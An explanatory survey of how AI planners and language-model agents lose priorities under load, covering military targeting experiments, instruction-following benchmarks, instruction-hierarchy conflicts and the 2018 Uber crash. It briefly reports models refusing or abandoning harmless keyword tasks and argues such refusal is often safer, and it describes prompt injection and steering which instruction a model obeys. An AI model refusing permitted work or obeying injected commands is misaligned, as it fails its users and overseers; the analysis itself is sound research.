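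Language models offer another way to replan. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, assign interceptors in a simulation. Conventional planners often score each pairing of interceptor and threat with a formula such as

cost = a × distance + b × relative speed + c × threat level + d × relevance to the mission

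and somebody has to choose the weights a to d. Autenrieb and Ostermann object that such weights are brittle and suit only particular scenarios. Their language model instead received the distances, closing speeds, arrival times, threat levels and priorities of the defended sites, together with the previous assignment and written instructions to avoid needless changes. It returned a list saying which interceptor should go to which threat. A conventional program checked the list, asked again if it was malformed, and took over the assignment after repeated errors.

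In the one scenario Autenrieb and Ostermann report, ten interceptors stopped all ten threats before any reached the three protected sites. Each query took one to two seconds, so the model worked from slightly outdated information. The conventional methods performed about equally well. Autenrieb and Ostermann call their result a proof of concept and leave thorough benchmarking to later work.

The experiment is a weak test of prioritization. With ten interceptors for ten threats that flew straight, the planner never had to leave a threat uncovered. It also received the threat levels and priorities, so it did not have to judge what mattered. Without numerical weights, the planner still had to balance competing goals, since the prompt lists short distances, few changes and protection of important sites without specifying what to do when these conflict. Explanations from such a planner also need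 checking. The paper's example of a possible response includes a statement that two interceptors changed targets, but its list of assignments is identical to the previous one in the sample prompt.

### When the system misidentifies the threat

All of these planners work on threats that have already been identified, and a US Air Force test shows that identification can fail badly. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental target-recognition program. The program worked well when its sensor viewed the ground at an angle and searched for a single surface-to-surface missile. With data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its confidence was about 90%.

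Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whose work Defense One cites, attributes this kind of brittleness to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can usually collect the missing images, but photographing another country's missiles from every angle is harder.

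This was a recognition error. The program had to identify an object, not rank several by importance, so the result is not evidence of prioritization collapse. The number of missiles rose from one to several, but the angle changed at the same time, and the report does not separate the two effects.

A recognition error can still ruin a later ranking, especially if the recognition program is overconfident. In the earlier example of threats worth 10, 6 and 5, if the program is 90% sure that the first threat is real when the true chance is 25%, a planner that multiplies value by confidence will count that threat as 9 instead of 2.5. These percentages are the Air Force's figures, borrowed for illustration, since accuracy in a test is not the same as the chance that one object is real.

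With three interceptors, the mistake makes no difference, because assigning one to each threat is still the best plan unless the true chance is below 18%. With two interceptors, the planner will cover the first and second threats and leave expected damage of 7.55, while covering the second and third would leave 5.8. The same recognition error therefore increases expected damage only when interceptors are scarce. If the program had reported a confidence of 25%, the planner would have chosen correctly despite the uncertainty.

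### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has tested planning software more directly in a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in April 2025. Software teams build tools for one part of a battle manager's job, and operators then try them in simulated scenarios.

The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, is the closest to weapon-target assignment because the tools had to recommend the best available weapon for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools responded in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human teams working alone, and matched their accuracy. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

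Major General Robert Claude was more guarded in an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that an algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but said that not all of the algorithm's options were viable. He gave the example of pairing a target with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor when the sky is cloudy.

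Such a tool uses the wrong probability of success in the objective. It may identify the target and weigh its importance correctly, but still recommend the wrong weapon because it leaves out a relevant input. This is not a recognition error, nor is it by itself a sign of overload. Claude suggested that the teams had too little time to build in the necessary checks.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and tools produced complete courses of action, such as plans to protect a disabled ship or reroute aircraft whose base was damaged. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people produced. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one.

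The gap is striking, but it is between the best of several tools and people working under unusual handicaps. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described these handicaps in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems, put them under time pressure and replaced the classified data they were used to with approximations. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts in a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

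The people in this experiment were overloaded, and the best tool's results show that the problems had better solutions. But Breaking Defense describes a failure of memory more than a failure of ranking. Someone who forgets how well a jammer works will choose badly even with perfect priorities. The organisers could have distinguished the two failures by giving some participants the company's cleaned-up data and comparing their plans with those of the others.

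The 97% figure has two other limits. The experiment did not fully simulate the weather, and organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, so the figure can't show that developers have fixed the kind of error Claude described. The figure also measures only whether plans were valid. A workable plan can still deal with the least urgent problem first, and Henley reports no score for whether the tools ranked the most urgent problem first.

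In May 2026, the Air Force and Space Force linked three kinds of tool in one experiment (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The first recommends actions against a target, the second ranks the capabilities best suited to each action, and the third builds a full plan around each ranked pair. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each tool gave the right answer 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73% of the time. If the ranking omits the best option, the planning tool also cannot add it back.

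The experiment may have measured such errors, but the early public results concern speed. An air battle manager said his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking without the tool and could do five or six in that time with it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way and that initial trends showed significantly faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

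A later experiment came even closer to the conditions that might cause a collapse. In the scenario described in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the rules of engagement changed while operators were working. The lead researcher described the operators' task as combining large amounts of data and prioritizing actions under intense time pressure. Software measured each trial as it ran, but the published account gives no error rates and doesn't report whether performance fell after the rules changed.

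### Who checks the ranking

For now, the main safeguard is a person who reviews the software's recommendations. This works best when the software's job is narrow. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programs, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can second-guess such a system because they still have a good intuition for what its results should look like.

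RAND's *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about using reinforcement learning for command decisions that involve many steps and a few consequential choices. Bunch and colleagues warn that larger applications need more training data than the US military may be able to supply, and that defining precisely what to train for becomes harder as the scope widens. People are also reluctant to trust decisions they can't follow, and they can't reasonably evaluate a process too large for them to carry out themselves. Bunch and colleagues therefore advise the military to begin with small problems.

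Software offers the most help when there are too many threats for a person to rank, which is also when a person is least able to check the ranking. In the DASH results, people working on their own produced valid plans only about half the time, so it is unclear how reliably they would spot an invalid plan from a machine. Recognising a bad plan may be much easier than devising a good one, but the published results don't test this.

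Testing before use could reduce the dependence on reviewers, but some parts of the problem are easier to test than others. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes narrow models based on physics, including weapon-target assignment, from broader models of combat. It cites research which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics had ever been adequately validated. Engineers can estimate an interceptor's chance of success from trials, but the value of a threat may depend on what an opponent intends, and no amount of data removes that uncertainty completely. The mistake about the decoy in the first example concerned its value, which is the harder part to test.

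The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that gives commanders ranked lists of targets or actions, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo. They argue that such software shapes a decision before any person considers it, and that its recommendations are hard to verify independently when time is short. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to this software, make a named individual accountable for each engagement, and test the software in realistic simulations with time pressure.

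A system can appear to have lost its priorities when training has given it the wrong goal. In one hypothetical case, training accidentally rewards a system for preferring low-value targets that are easy to confirm over high-value ones. Suppose it earns one point for each confirmed result, and can confirm a target worth 2 with probability 0.9 and a target worth 10 with probability 0.3. It will rank the first target higher, although the second has the higher expected value (3 compared with 1.8). It would make this choice even if those were the only two targets. Comparing its ranking with the intended values would reveal the problem, but adding more targets or giving it more time would not.

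Independent testing of this kind appears to be scarce. A short 2026 briefing from the Royal Australian Air Force describes the growing role of AI in US targeting during Operation Epic Fury. It reports expert warnings that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, testing infrastructure and evaluation processes to verify such systems independently. These warnings do not establish that any particular system ranked its targets badly.

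Evidence of that would require a more specific experiment than the ones the Air Force has described in public. Testers would give a planner the correct identities, values and probabilities, then add threats while keeping the number of interceptors fixed. They would compare the expected damage under the planner's plan with that under the best plan they could compute. They could then repeat the trial with the planner's own identifications and valuations, and attribute any further loss to these inputs. Chen and colleagues already compare simple rules with optimal ones in simulation, so the method is available. The published DASH accounts include speed, the number of options and the share of valid plans, but not this comparison.

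## Language-model agents with too many, contradictory or changing instructions

A language-model agent receives its instructions as text, so anyone can overload it by adding instructions or irrelevant material, writing two instructions that conflict, or changing the situation partway through a task. In 2025, each of these caused large failures in leading models. The best models of 2026 can follow about ten times as many simple instructions as their predecessors, but models still differ widely in whether they obey the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions. Reinforcement learning also sometimes produces agents whose reasoning looks varied but depends less and less on the input.

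### From a language model to an agent

A language model continues a text one token at a time. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a context containing the system prompt, the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far. It writes reasoning and then an action, such as a web search or an email. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again.

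In RL terms, the context is the observation and the model is the policy. Developers first train the model to predict text and follow instructions. Many then apply RL, in which the agent attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the text of the better ones more likely. An ambulance dispatcher built this way would have its standing orders, the callers' words and its own notes in one long text. The dispatcher might contain no explicit list of priorities, so its operators would have to infer its ranking from what it wrote and did.

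### Five hundred keywords in one report

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, measured how well models follow a list of instructions as it grows. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks a model to write a business report that includes certain exact words, such as "accountability", and each word counts as a separate instruction. The list grows from 10 words to 500 in steps of 10, with five runs at each length, and a program checks which words appear. For five of the 20 models, the table gives the share of required words included, with the approximate number in parentheses.

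| Model | 10 keywords | 100 keywords | 250 keywords | 500 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% (10) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
| o3, high effort | 100% (10) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% (10) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
| o4-mini | 100% (10) | 97.8% (98) | 86.8% (217) | 34.4% (172) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% (10) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |

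The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They stayed almost perfect up to 150 keywords or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 lost accuracy at a fairly steady rate. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku's decline as exponential, but Haiku included about 42 keywords whether the list had 100 or 500. Its response time barely changed either, so a simpler explanation may be that it wrote reports of much the same length. That is a limit on capacity, and it isn't evidence that the model's prioritization collapsed.

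More troublingly, o4-mini included 217 keywords from a list of 250 but only 172 from a list of 500, so it would have included more if it had ignored half the longer list. Its average response time also fell from 436 seconds to 29 between the two lists, which suggests that it reasoned much less about the harder task.

As the keyword lists grew, the errors shifted from altered keywords, such as "accountable" for "accountability", toward missing ones. With 50 keywords, GPT-4.1 left out one for every one it altered. With 500, it left out more than five.

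The models also followed earlier instructions more reliably, at least for part of the range. With 50 keywords, GPT-4.1 mini broke instructions in the last third of the list 1.5 times as often as those in the first third. The ratio was 3.4 with 100 keywords and 1.6 with 500. In nearly all the models, this bias peaked at around 150 to 200 instructions. Jaroslawicz and colleagues interpret the later decline as a shift from selective to uniform failure, but for the weakest models it is partly arithmetic. A model that breaks 90% of all instructions must break at least 70% of those in the first third, so the ratio can't exceed 1.43. GPT-4.1 mini was still far from any such ceiling at 500 keywords, so its bias did weaken.

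IFScale measures how many instructions a model can follow better than it measures whether the model prioritizes the important ones, because every keyword counts the same. A real list of instructions mixes style with safety, and a model that favours early instructions could drop a vital one near the end. A direct test of prioritization would mark twenty of the 500 keywords as essential and count how many of those twenty the model includes.

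The 2025 scores are out of date. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, repeated the experiment in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026). It reproduced the old curves with three of the original models, then tested newer ones. These included all 500 keywords, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop keywords at around 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half of 5,000, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of them. The weakness therefore now appears at loads roughly ten times as large, with wide differences between models.

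Some of the new failures are different in kind. On very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance for reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a message that the full report was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 often returned an error because combinations of harmless words triggered a safety filter, and Arize had to remove many words and retry. An open refusal is a kind of fallback, and it is often safer than a finished report with half its instructions missing and no warning.

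Arize published its results as a blog post with few runs for some models (92 calls for GPT-5.5 and 56 for DeepSeek V4 Pro), and keywords are about the simplest instructions possible. Still, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tests 10 to 160 instructions in different formats and positions, describes the decline with growing numbers of instructions as robust and often replicated. Even at 99% accuracy, a model given 5,000 instructions breaks 50 of them, and the score doesn't show whether those were the important ones. If a task requires the model to follow every instruction, and it follows each with probability 0.99 independently of the others, its chance of complete success is 37% for 100 instructions and under 1% for 500. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* studies this stricter standard with a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check constraints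 that must all hold at once.

### Two pieces of fruit and a probability puzzle

More reasoning helped models keep track of long lists, but it can make irrelevant material more harmful. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models almost trivial questions. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In one version the distractors are numerical statements, such as probabilities, and in another they are Python code. Each version has 2,500 questions.

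Gema and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled experiment, they asked for a set amount, such as none, 1,024 tokens or 4,096 tokens. In the natural experiment, they let each model choose how much to reason, collected five answers to every question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

With little or no reasoning, every model was almost perfect on the version with numerical distractors. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy on that version fell to 85–90% in both the controlled and natural experiments. With code as the distractor, it fell to about 80% in the controlled experiment. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five numerical distractors, but only in the natural experiment. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy on the code version improved with longer reasoning in the controlled experiment.

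The controlled results are better evidence that reasoning length caused the errors. In the natural experiment, a model that starts to work through an irrelevant puzzle will write more, so the distraction may cause the longer reasoning rather than result from it. That could explain DeepSeek R1's steep fall, which did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, but it can't explain Claude Opus 4's decline, which appeared in both experiments.

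In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. Gema and colleagues noticed that the models tried to use all the information in the prompt, which helps when all of it is relevant. Softmax dispersion may also contribute as the context grows, though five short distractors are few compared with the number of items that usually causes it.

Repeated passes over a prompt can lower a model's accuracy on easy questions and raise it on hard ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that on each pass a model heading for the right answer has a 2% chance of switching to a distractor, and a model heading for a wrong one has an 8% chance of switching back. Over many passes, its accuracy approaches 80% wherever it started, so extra passes help only if it started below 80%. Ten passes would lower accuracy from 100% to 87% on an easy question and raise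 it from 30% to 63% on a hard one.

The finding is limited in scope. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce the same models' accuracy, even when a test included irrelevant sentences. The effect also depends on how a question looks. When Gema and colleagues framed the distractors as famous paradoxes in the controlled experiment, o3 did better as the number of distractors rose. They suggest that a familiar puzzle leads the model to treat the question as difficult, and that more distractors make the puzzle harder to recognise.

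Claude Opus 4's errors qualify as a mild case of prioritization collapse by the usual test. The same model answered correctly without reasoning, so the task was solvable with the information it had.

*Lost in the Noise* (January 2026) extends the test to harder tasks, including questions that require several facts and a simulated customer-service job. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on those two tasks and less accurate on two others. With distractors that closely resembled useful material, longer answers were less accurate on every task and for every model. The distractors also made the models write more. The study did not set the length of the answers it compared, so it has the cause-and-effect problem described above. It also predates models such as GPT-5.5, so it does not show whether the weakness has shrunk since then.

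### When the developer and the user disagree

An agent often has to choose between instructions from different sources. Under the usual rule, called the instruction hierarchy, the developer's system prompt outranks the user's message, and both outrank text the agent finds in a web page or an email. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in material the agent reads. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that the attack succeeds when the agent obeys this command over its higher-ranked instructions.

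Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the rule with harmless conflicts that a program could check. In one example, the system prompt requires at least ten sentences, and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The researchers combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts, including English versus French and capital letters versus lower case. They tested each conflict both ways, swapping which instruction went in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

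When a model received only one of the instructions, it followed it between 75% and 91% of the time. When two conflicted, the six models obeyed only the higher-ranked one in these shares of responses, averaged over several ways of writing the prompts:

| Model | Followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% |
| Claude | 29.9% |
| Llama 70B | 16.4% |
| Llama 8B | 10.1% |
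| Qwen | 9.6% |

Telling the model to always follow the system prompt's constraint helped in some cases, but the best result was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o on short prompts. Larger models were not reliably better.

A low score can mean that a model obeyed the wrong source, or that it satisfied neither instruction, perhaps by mixing the two languages. Geng and colleagues separate these cases with a ratio:

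priority adherence = system prompt followed ÷ (system prompt followed + user followed)

A hypothetical model that follows the system prompt in 40% of responses, the user in 10% and neither in 50% has a ratio of 0.8. It usually ranks the sources correctly but often fails to carry out the instruction it prioritizes. A model that follows the system prompt in 40% of responses and the user in 60% has a ratio of 0.4, but the table would give both models the same score.

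Models often failed to resolve a conflict even when they mentioned it. Llama 70B mentioned the contradiction in about a fifth of its responses, more often than any other model. In those responses, it followed the user 38% of the time and the system prompt 31%. GPT-4o almost never followed the user after mentioning a conflict, but it satisfied neither instruction in about half of those cases. Geng and colleagues also found that models strongly favored certain kinds of instruction, regardless of their source.

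Two short instructions are hardly an overload, and the models could follow either one. Most of these models had probably never properly learned the order of precedence. This ranking failure dates from training, and longer lists would be needed to show how it develops under load. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a way to test this. Its prompts give each instruction a privilege number, such as 12 for a ban on type hints in code. When instructions conflict, the one with the lower number takes precedence, or the later one if the numbers are equal. A short program could apply this rule to any number of levels, so missing information cannot explain why a model fails as levels are added. The design also suits companies in which an agent takes instructions from people at many ranks.

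Later tests suggest that the weakness persists in some models but not all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that, of eight models, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others showed no clear preference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system prompt, although size had helped little in the older Llama models.

The same study examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, which usually followed the user. A simple linear calculation on that activity could predict which instruction the model would follow. When the researchers shifted the activity in a suitable direction, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. This shows that the model represents the outcome of the conflict in a form that others can read and change, but not that it represents which instruction ought to take priority. The researchers tested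 the intervention on one model and four of the benchmark's 41 conflicts.

Models that grade other models can also introduce the problem. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) asked such judges to choose the better of two responses. On a set of examples in which the system prompt and the user often disagreed, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing because they tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user. Random errors would have left them near chance, so these judges were wrongly putting the user above the system prompt with some consistency. If a developer used their scores as rewards in RL, the next model would learn to do the same.

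One remedy is to train models on conflicting instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses programs to write a complete response to each of two conflicting instructions, then trains the model to prefer the response that obeys the system prompt. Swapping the two instructions gives a second example. Without the swap, a model might learn to prefer long answers because the system prompt always asked for them. With the swap, each instruction is in the system prompt once, so only an instruction's source predicts which response is right. The ambulance program needed the same remedy when loud callers always had the worst injuries. Other methods encode the priority of each piece of text in the numbers that the model receives, or use RL with attacks that adapt as the model improves.

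Most of this work still tests single responses. IH-Benchmark points out that an earlier test, IHEval, supplies tool results that its designers wrote in advance. An agent in real use chooses its own tools, and each choice affects what it reads next and therefore which conflicts it encounters.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests agents in a simulated world of everyday applications such as email and shopping. *ARE* (2025) describes its 1,120 scenarios. Time flows continuously in all of them, and events can change the world while the agent is working. In an invented example, a user asks the agent to find out which of three colleagues is booking a taxi, and to book one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. While the agent waits, a colleague sends a message moving the meeting to another building. The agent has to remember the deadline, notice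 the message and change the destination before it books.

Other scenarios include ambiguous requests, noise and applications run by other agents. A program checks every action that changes the simulated world, so an agent can't pass just by writing a plausible closing message.

*Gaia2* (2026) reports that GPT-5, at its highest reasoning level, scored best overall, completing 42% of scenarios on the first attempt, but it failed on the time-sensitive ones. Kimi K2, the best open model, completed 21%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures reflect the state of the art in 2025.

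The contrast between GPT-5's overall score and its failures under time pressure illustrates a trade-off. More reasoning usually improves a plan, but the information behind the plan gets older in the meantime. A small model with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose the quality of a plan rises towards 1 with reasoning time s, at a speed set by a constant τ, and the plan loses relevance at the rate at which old readings do, with a correlation time T. Then

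value = (1 − exp(−s/τ)) × exp(−s/T)

and the best reasoning time is

s = τ × ln(1 + T/τ)

Suppose τ is 30 seconds. If the situation's correlation time is ten minutes, the best reasoning time is 91 seconds and the plan is worth 0.82. If the correlation time is one minute, the best reasoning time is 33 seconds and the plan is worth 0.38. An agent that still reasons for 91 seconds gets only 0.21. A reasoning time that is best in a slow situation can therefore lose almost half the achievable value in a fast one.

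Other forms of overload lengthen the delay. In IFScale, o3 at high effort took 26 seconds to write a report with 10 keywords and 220 seconds to write one with 250. The distractors in *Lost in the Noise* also lengthened the models' reasoning. So an agent that receives many messages at once may take the longest to reason when its information is going out of date most quickly.

A possible solution is to act before the reasoning is complete, as the arcade agents did when they used a fast reflex policy during a slow search. In the taxi example, a small, fast model could hold the booking as soon as the colleague's message arrived, while a larger one worked out the new route. But the small model, which has the least time, would then have to do the ranking and recognise that this message justifies an interruption and a newsletter does not.

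Stopping the simulated clock while the agent reasons would show whether it failed a timed task because it was slow or because of its priorities. If the agent then succeeded, its delay had caused the earlier failure. If it still booked the taxi to the old address, it had either overlooked the message or judged it unimportant.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

Reinforcement learning can make an agent's reasoning less responsive to its situation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. During training, the agents' reasoning stayed fluent and varied but came to depend less on the particular problem they were given. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

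Researchers often monitor such training through entropy, a measure of variety. If a model writes many different things in response to the same input, its entropy is high, which they take as a sign of health. But entropy doesn't reveal whether the model would write the same things in response to any other input. For that, Wang and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much a piece of reasoning reveals about the input that produced it. With X for the input and Z for the reasoning, the two quantities add up to the total variety:

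H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Here H(Z|X) is the variety within one input and I(X;Z) is the dependence on the input. Suppose an ambulance program receives four equally common kinds of call and picks at random among the plans available for each kind. Measured in bits, where two bits distinguish four equally likely options, there are four extreme cases:

| Plans the program writes | Variety within one input | Dependence on the input | Name in *RAGEN-2* |
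|---|---|---|---|
| Four different plans for each kind of call | 2 | 2 | Diverse reasoning |
| The same four plans for every kind | 2 | 0 | Template collapse |
| One different plan for each kind | 0 | 2 | Compressed reasoning |
| The same plan for every kind | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

Someone who monitored only the variety within one input could not tell the two cases apart, even though the second program ignores the call.

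The exact mutual information between long texts is impractical to calculate, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a piece of reasoning and calculate the probability that the model would generate it from each input in the batch. The match succeeds if the probability is highest for the input that actually produced the reasoning. With 64 inputs, reasoning that didn't depend on the input would be matched correctly about 1.6% of the time.

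They trace the collapse to the rewards. For each prompt, the agent makes several attempts, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average:

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward for that prompt

If half the attempts earn 1 and half earn 0, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and training can favour what the successful attempts did. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that prompt. Two other parts of the training objective still apply, because they don't depend on the reward. One encourages variety, and the other, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to its original version. Wang and colleagues found by measurement that the task's influence on training grew with the spread of rewards, while the influence of the other terms stayed flat. When rewards vary little on many prompts, the other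 terms dominate, and the agent drifts towards reasoning that would suit any input.

The proposed remedy is to update the model only on the prompts whose rewards vary most. At each step, the method ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, the total is 12.8 and the first three are enough. As the agent improves, it succeeds on every attempt at more of the prompts, so the filter removes more of them. Each training step is 26% to 41% faster because fewer prompts enter the update.

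For a model with three billion parameters, filtering raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on a navigation task with slippery ice. It made almost no difference on two mathematical tasks where the model already scored above 90%. The average also rose across other training algorithms and models, though some individual scores fell slightly. The size of the gain is uncertain, because in further comparisons with what appears to be the same Sokoban setup, the filtered agents reached 24% and 38%, and the unfiltered ones between 13% and 17%.

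A more direct experiment supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues sorted the Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The agents trained on the two quarters with the most varied rewards solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, and the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. Dependence on the input also fell with each step down in reward variance. When the ice was so slippery that luck decided most outcomes, rewards varied for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices, and the filter predictably lost its advantage.

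The evidence on the KL penalty is weaker. The penalty keeps an agent close to its original version, so it should preserve that version's dependence on the input. In the main analysis, adjusting the penalty and the reward for variety changed entropy more than it changed mutual information. But in supplementary training curves, both kept mutual information stable in conditions where an unfiltered run lost it.

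Mutual information is also an imperfect guide to success. Over many runs, its correlation with the success rate was at most 0.39, compared with slightly negative correlations for entropy. In one comparison, the agent that kept only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle solved 16.8% of puzzles with an input-dependence score of 0.20, while the unfiltered agent solved 12.9% with a score of 0.83. Mutual information may be most useful as an early warning, since it declined before the success rate did in the training runs.

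The agents in these experiments were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most were versions of Qwen2.5, a model from 2024. The results therefore show that the training method carries a risk, but they do not show that the leading models of 2026 have this fault. The mechanism also differs from a loss of plasticity, because the network may still be able to learn if it receives rewards that distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

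Template collapse counts as prioritization collapse only if the agent's actions suffer too. Wang and colleagues measure the agent's reasoning but not its actions, and an agent could write boilerplate and still choose its move based on the puzzle. A tester could change one important detail, such as the position of a box, and check whether the action changes when it should. An agent that passed would still have its priorities, but people would learn very little about them from reading its reasoning.

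## Uber's test car and the pedestrian it kept reclassifying, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each new label, it discarded the record of where she had been, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed emergency braking for one second.

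Most of the evidence comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The Board named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause, so the software's failure to rank the hazard only partly explains the crash.

### How the car predicted movement

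The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It also stored each object's earlier positions as a tracking history.

The software used an object's label to determine its presumed goal. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history to predict a path, and adjusted the car's speed or steering if that path crossed the car's own.

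The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it continuously labelled them as pedestrians and measured their speed.

When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and started again from its current position. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation, also describes this rule.

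### The last 5.6 seconds

The table shows the label and predicted path at each recorded change. Radar supplied the first label and lidar the rest.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
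| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

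The radar estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed. The London ambulance system similarly failed to match a second call to the emergency already on its list.

The software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right 1.5 seconds before impact. She kept walking, and by 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. The car was already slowing, but only for a right turn at the next junction. An alert sounded at 0.2 seconds. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

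### Keeping positions or starting again

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough reconstruction of what the tracking history could have shown. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the central median when the radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, about 20 feet from the median, so she was walking at roughly 5.9 feet per second. The car's lane lay between 33 and 47 feet from the median.

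The car was then 243 feet away and would have covered that distance in about 3.7 seconds at its current speed. By then Herzberg would have been about 42 feet from the median, well inside the car's lane. A tracker that extended her movement in a straight line would therefore have predicted the collision 2.7 seconds before Uber's software did.

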